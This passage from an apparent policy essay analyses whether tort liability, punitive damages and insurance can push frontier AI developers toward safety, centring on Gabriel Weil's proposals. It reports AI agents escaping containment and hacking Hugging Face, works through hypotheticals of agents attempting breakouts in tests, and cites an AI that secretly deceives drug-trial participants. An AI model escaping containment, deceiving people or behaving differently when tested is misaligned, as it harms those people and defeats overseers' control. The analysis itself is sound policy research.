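Anthropic also warns in its filing that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident. Insurers have reached similar conclusions. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional wording for general liability policies that excludes harm from generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

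Specialist firms such as Armilla and AIUC still arrange insurance for losses from AI errors, after testing or auditing the customer's system. But these policies mostly suit businesses that use AI, whose losses are smaller and more frequent than a frontier developer's. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though another of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million is less than a third of the damage that California's law treats as catastrophic.

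Liability is a stronger threat to a developer with billions in the bank if it has little insurance, because it would pay for most of the harm itself. But it also has no insurer to inspect its test environments and charge it more if they are weak, as insurers did with old fuel tanks in Michigan.

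## Which findings from other industries apply to AI developers?

In other industries, liability made organizations more careful mainly where they had a precaution that worked and expected to pay if they skipped it. AI developers fit that description fairly well for everyday harms, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to hurt himself or an agent hacking one company, but badly for catastrophes, meaning harms too large for the developer and its insurers to pay for. A developer worth $500 billion has at most a tenth of the financial incentive it should have to prevent a $5 trillion disaster. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making up the difference with large penalties for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. For the $500 billion developer, those penalties could make up the full difference only if such accidents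 are at least nine times as likely as the disaster.

| What liability needs in order to work | Experience elsewhere | Everyday AI harms | Catastrophic AI harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A precaution that works at a reasonable cost | Factories had machine guards, but vaccine makers had no safer vaccine | Often available | Only partly known |
| A court that can say what due care is | Care improved where courts held doctors to a national standard | Starting to emerge | Unclear |
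| A victim who can trace the harm and sue | Few negligently injured patients sue | Often, unless the AI's role is hidden | Possibly too late to matter |
| A company that can pay | Small Texas drillers couldn't | Yes, for the largest developers | No |
| A cost that reaches the people who decide | Insurance shields company directors | Partly | Partly, but competition may matter more |

### Precautions that exist and precautions that don't

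AI developers already have some precautions that resemble the guards on factory machines. OpenAI cut off live internet access during frontier training after its agents escaped, and Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended chats. Neither step required a scientific discovery, so each company could have acted earlier.

Effective precautions against catastrophic risks are harder to identify. Weil writes that nobody currently knows how to build AI systems that stay safe however capable they become. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) finds little consensus on how to make many AI systems safer beyond broad ideas such as audits and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). A developer that has already taken the known precautions can still do more research or wait.

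Negligence liability gives an AI developer little reason to research new precautions, because courts usually require only established ones. Strict liability gives it a reason, but a weak one if rivals can copy the results. Suppose a $100 million project would cut the expected liability of each of five developers by $40 million. The project would save the industry $200 million, but the developer that paid for it would lose $60 million. Weil concedes in a post for the Institute for Law & AI that liability alone can't solve this problem.

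A developer that delays a release may fall behind a rival. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company cares about its survival as well as its current assets. If accidents are the main threat to its survival, the company may take even more care than is ideal. If commercial failure is the main threat, it takes less care than the judgment-proof model predicts. For example, a developer might think that a long delay for testing would cut its chance of a ruinous accident from 2 to 1 percent but raise its chance of losing to competitors from 20 to 25 percent. It would release its AI model without the delay, despite fearing a lawsuit.

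### Where a standard of care could come from

Courts could base the standard of care on industry custom. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) reports that standards are emerging around red teaming, risk analysis and outside audits. But a standard based on custom doesn't require any change from a developer that already does what its rivals do. The old locality rule was similar in that it held doctors only to the customary practice in their area.

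Courts can require more care than is customary in an industry. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the rule that tugboat operators had a duty to use radio receivers to hear weather warnings, regardless of what other operators did, and argues that AI developers likewise have a duty to act on their own safety logs and risk assessments. A developer that ignored a warning would breach this duty, but a careful developer still wouldn't know how much testing is enough.

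Statutes offer courts limited guidance on the standard of care. California's SB 53 largely leaves developers to decide how demanding their safety frameworks are, so a court that borrowed its standard from those frameworks would mostly be holding each developer to its own promises.

Like SB 53's fines, that could discourage developers from promising much. In their Axios column *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out that the companies that warn most honestly about their products also create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable. They expect company lawyers to push for less candor. They also give the counterargument that a record of warnings and safeguards may help a developer show that it took the danger seriously.

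Whether publishing a framework helps or hurts a developer depends on how courts use it. For example, a developer may be deciding whether to promise an outside audit before each release. If breaking the promise proves negligence and keeping it doesn't help the developer's defense, the developer is safer promising nothing. If keeping it counts as evidence of due care, the promise may be worth making. And if courts expect an audit from every frontier developer, the developer gains little by leaving it out of the framework. So courts could use frameworks without much discouraging developers from publishing them, provided that courts also judge developers by precautions they never promised. Nobody has measured how developers respond to these uses of frameworks.

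A more fundamental problem with negligence is that a developer would owe nothing for a catastrophe if it had taken every established precaution. This is the activity-level problem from the basic model. The lawyer Donald Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk from AI agents.

### Tracing the harm

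People hurt by a chatbot often have good evidence because the conversations are on record, whereas hospital patients may never learn that a mistake caused their injury. But Schwarcz and Wolff note that a company hit by a cyberattack may not find out that the attacker used AI to write the malware.

Developers can be slow to notice incidents. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), joined by three other advocacy groups, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It alleges that OpenAI took days to discover the Hugging Face attack, and that several developers then investigated dozens, hundreds and eventually thousands of possible incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these allegations are roughly right, many incidents are discovered only when a developer searches its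 own records, and the developer then controls most of the evidence against it.

A victim who identifies the model must still show that its developer is liable. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents address this question, partly because a model's behavior depends on both the developer and the customer who deploys it. If a user tricked the model into ignoring its safeguards, the developer can argue that the user broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow that defense only when the trick was sophisticated, since otherwise a developer with weak safeguards could blame whoever got past them.

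A developer can contribute to a harm too indirectly for any court to hold it liable. Weil imagines that Meta releases a model anyone can download, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI cuts corners to stay ahead of them. If OpenAI's next system then hurts someone, Meta won't be liable.

### Money, and the people who control it

The largest developers can pay for everyday harms. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance didn't fully cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In 2025, Trout considered which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, which he thought was about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. He judged that it wouldn't bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, but might bankrupt startups such as Mistral and Cohere, and possibly Anthropic. Anthropic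 now has $131 billion on hand, so it could easily cover a liability of that size.

Trout was surprised to conclude that a lack of assets isn't the main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That is a hunch, but his reason is plausible. Many industry leaders believe that whoever wins the race to build human-level AI will shape humanity's future, and a fine matters little compared with that.

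Leaders of AI developers are less likely than the factory manager to leave before the company has to pay damages. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as leaving its founders largely in charge indefinitely, so they are likely to still be there when a lawsuit ends. Whether the engineers who set up a test bear any of the cost depends on how the company assigns budgets and blame, and there is little public evidence about that.

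### Behavior that nobody chose

Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told its agents to attack Hugging Face, and fining the company doesn't punish the agents. A penalty can only affect how people train, test and contain a model, and whether they train or release it at all. Similarly, liability may not stop a nurse from misreading a label, but it can lead the hospital to redesign the label.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests a year, its agents try to break out in 1 percent of them, and its containment stops nine out of ten attempts. Ten attempts would succeed. Containment that stopped 99 out of 100 would reduce that to one. Training that halved the number of attempts would reduce it to five, and so would running half as many tests. Strict liability, unlike negligence, would make the developer pay even for escapes that no known precaution would have stopped. The developer would therefore have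 a reason to run dangerous tests less often until it had better precautions.

A developer might remove the signs of a problem instead of the problem, just as a manager might earn a bonus for low injury counts by discouraging reports. For example, the developer might train its agents until they stop trying to escape in tests, but they may still try elsewhere.

### When the harm is ten times the company's value

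Take a developer worth $500 billion, with a 0.2 percent chance each year of causing a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm. A precaution would halve that chance. Its yearly value to society is

0.1% × $5,000bn = $5bn.

But the developer can't lose more than it is worth, so the value to the developer is only

0.1% × $500bn = $0.5bn.

Because of the judgment-proof problem, the developer will refuse the precaution if it costs $2 billion a year, even under strict liability and even though the precaution is worth more than twice that. The developer will refuse any precaution that costs between $0.5 billion and $5 billion.

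The developer would bear at most a tenth of the harm. It may expect to bear less, because the government might rescue it or the disaster might leave no court able to rule against it. A developer worth more would bear a larger share. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Anthropic might go public at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, which would raise the share to a fifth.

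Insurance can't cover a gap this large. A $20 billion policy would cover 0.4 percent of the loss, and halving the risk would save the insurer about $20 million a year. Trout estimates the combined surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, less than a quarter of the loss.

### Weil's proposal

Weil starts from the premise that AI developers impose risks on people who have no say and get little of the profit. The premise is hard to dispute, though developers also create benefits that they can't charge for.

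He then argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that negligence won't make developers pay for these risks. Victims would have to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, declining to build the system doesn't count. He would therefore apply strict liability to a class of AI harms. Courts could do this by treating the training and deployment of unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, or legislatures could require it. Courts may have limited room to do so because American law usually reserves this label for uncommon activities, and many businesses deploy frontier models even though only a few companies train them.

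His next premise is that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. Nobody can confirm this, but the proposal depends only on the weaker claim that such disasters make up a substantial part of the risk.

The last premise is that the faults that could cause a disaster will sometimes cause a smaller accident first. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it secretly deceives or pressures people into joining. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would award the $2 billion as punitive damages, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

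In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), Weil gives a general formula for a plaintiff's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm that nobody could pay for. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. E<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across all such injuries. If a precaution halves the risk of the injury, E<sub>P</sub> is 1 when it also halves the risk of catastrophe and 0.2 when it cuts that risk by only 10 percent.

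The drug trial example leaves out the chance that the trial would go well. If the deception had only a 1-in-10 chance of happening and coming to light, a developer facing a $2 billion penalty would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The penalty would have to be $20 billion for the expected payment to match the risk. The formula gives the right answer if C<sub>T</sub> is the harm expected in advance, but Weil suggests that courts could use the harm that actually occurred, which would make the penalty too small.

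Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer couldn't deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money instead. If the developer's leaders underestimated the danger, more cautious insurers and investors could still prevent deployment.

### What a penalty for warning incidents would have to be

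In the $5 trillion example, the developer can pay for $500 billion of the harm, leaving $4.5 trillion uncovered. The expected uncovered harm is 0.2 percent of that, or $9 billion a year. If the developer pays only when a smaller warning incident occurs, the penalty has to be $9 billion divided by the yearly chance of such an incident.

| Yearly chance of a warning incident | Penalty needed | Could a $500bn developer pay it? |
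|---|---|---|
| 10% | $90bn | Yes |
| 2% | $450bn | Barely |
| 1% | $900bn | No |

Suppose the chance is 10 percent, and the precaution halves both that chance and the chance of disaster. The precaution then saves the developer 5 percent of $90 billion, or $4.5 billion a year, on top of the $0.5 billion it already saved. The total is $5 billion, which is what the precaution is worth to society, and the developer will spend $2 billion on it.

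The penalty can't exceed $500 billion, so the chance of a warning incident has to be at least 1.8 percent, nine times the chance of disaster. For a $50 trillion disaster, a warning incident would have to be at least 99 times as likely as the disaster.

The proposal also works only if someone finds out about the incident. A developer that hides one would save $90 billion, which is a much stronger reason for secrecy than any Michigan gas station had. The proposal would therefore need mandatory reporting, severe penalties for concealment and probably outside inspectors.

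The precaution must also reduce both the risk of warning incidents and the risk of the disaster. If the developer found a cheap way to eliminate only the warning incidents, it would save $9 billion a year while the disaster stayed just as likely. Weil acknowledges this danger in the discussion under his summary and says the formula should put heavy weight on the link between the two risks, but no jury would apply the formula if the incidents stopped.

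Finally, courts would have to allow punitive damages this large. A $90 billion penalty for an accident that did $10 million of harm would be 9,000 times the damage. Weil accepts that courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, dislike high multiples, and have never based an award on a disaster that didn't happen. He thinks legislation is the more likely route, though constitutional limits on punitive damages would still be an obstacle.

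### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that nobody knows the chance of catastrophe. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that chance, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. He suggests testing whether a model could cause particular disasters and how likely it would be to do so. Experts would add up the results to get a minimum estimate, based on what the developer should have known at the time.

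This answers only part of the objection, because a jury needs a more precise number than a regulator does. A regulator can justify ordering the $2 billion precaution in the example if it is confident only that the precaution cuts the yearly chance of disaster by more than 0.04 percentage points. A jury has to choose a figure, and if it puts the original chance at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the penalty falls from $90 billion to $9 billion. A developer may prepare for the wrong penalty if it can't predict the amount within a factor of ten.

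Courts are also slow. Weil responds that developers act on the liability they expect, so a legislature should set the rules before the first case. This is convincing as long as developers believe the rules will still apply when a court reaches a verdict.

He concedes that his approach fails if disasters come without warning, or if developers expect them to come that way. In 2024 he saw no strong reason to think so. The many escapes and unauthorized intrusions of 2026 support his view so far, although they don't show that the worst failures would also start small.

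He has less to say about foreign competitors. A treaty under which the United States and China enforced each other's judgments would help, but he doubts it is feasible. Liability would also be much less effective if governments took over AI development. Both problems affect most regulation too.

Critics also worry that liability would reduce innovation. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter article, warns that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt." Weil replies that liability stops only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, provided it reflects those risks accurately, and that governments should subsidize wider benefits instead of letting developers escape the cost of their risks. This reasoning is sound, but it depends on accurate estimates of risk. If a jury overstates the risk tenfold, the penalties could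 stop useful projects, as lawsuits seem to have stopped production of some small aircraft.

### The case for negligence or regulation

Weil was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. They suggest the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. It required nuclear operators to carry insurance but capped their liability. Weil objects that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe but not advanced AI, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes.

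More recent critics doubt that insurers can do what Weil wants. Schwarcz and Wolff compare AI risks with cyberattacks. Cyber insurers lacked data, relied on questionnaires, and often based premiums on a customer's revenue instead of its security. After a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, they doubled or tripled many premiums. The lawyers they hired to manage incidents sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had failed, because it could be used in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurance to do more to limit AI companies' liability than to reduce their risks.

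Others are more optimistic. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) predicts that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, noting that American cyber insurance has grown into a $16.6 billion business. A market that size shows that insurers can sell coverage, but it doesn't show that their customers are safer. Schwarcz and Wolff have the better argument about catastrophes, because insurers have no past losses from which to learn what works.

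Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to strict liability because of its cost. Many victims already have health insurance, and under strict liability they would also pay, through higher prices, for the developer's insurance against the same injuries. If strict liability prevented $10 million of injuries but added $30 million in insurance costs, the people it was meant to protect would be worse off. This argument is good for everyday injuries but weak for catastrophes, for which most victims have no coverage. Courts may give Geistfeld's views weight because he is also the reporter for a project on civil liability for AI at the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements.

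In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), Logue proposes a no-fault system, modeled on workers' compensation, for physical injuries from products such as self-driving cars and medical AI. He would impose it only where the company can reduce the risk more cheaply than anyone else, consumers have little incentive to avoid the risk, and the injuries are independent enough of one another to insure. He rejects it for financial advice because a market crash hurts many people at once. The same reasoning would rule it out for an AI catastrophe. Abraham and Sharkey also argue, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), that different AI harms call for different rules.

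Another proposal would spread the largest losses across the industry. If one developer couldn't pay for a disaster, the others would cover the rest, with shares based on how risky each company is. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests estimating that risk from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. This would provide more money to cover each developer's liabilities. But like a gas station that pays a flat fee into a state fund, a company that improved its containment would still owe the same share, unless the formula also measured precautions.

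American politicians have shown more interest in liability than in detailed regulation. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability. Schwarcz and Wolff would start with mandatory reporting of risks and incidents. They think governments waited about twenty years too long to require it for cyberattacks, so insurers and regulators had little evidence about which defenses work. Weil's penalties would also depend on these reports, since a jury can't punish a developer for a near miss that nobody reported.
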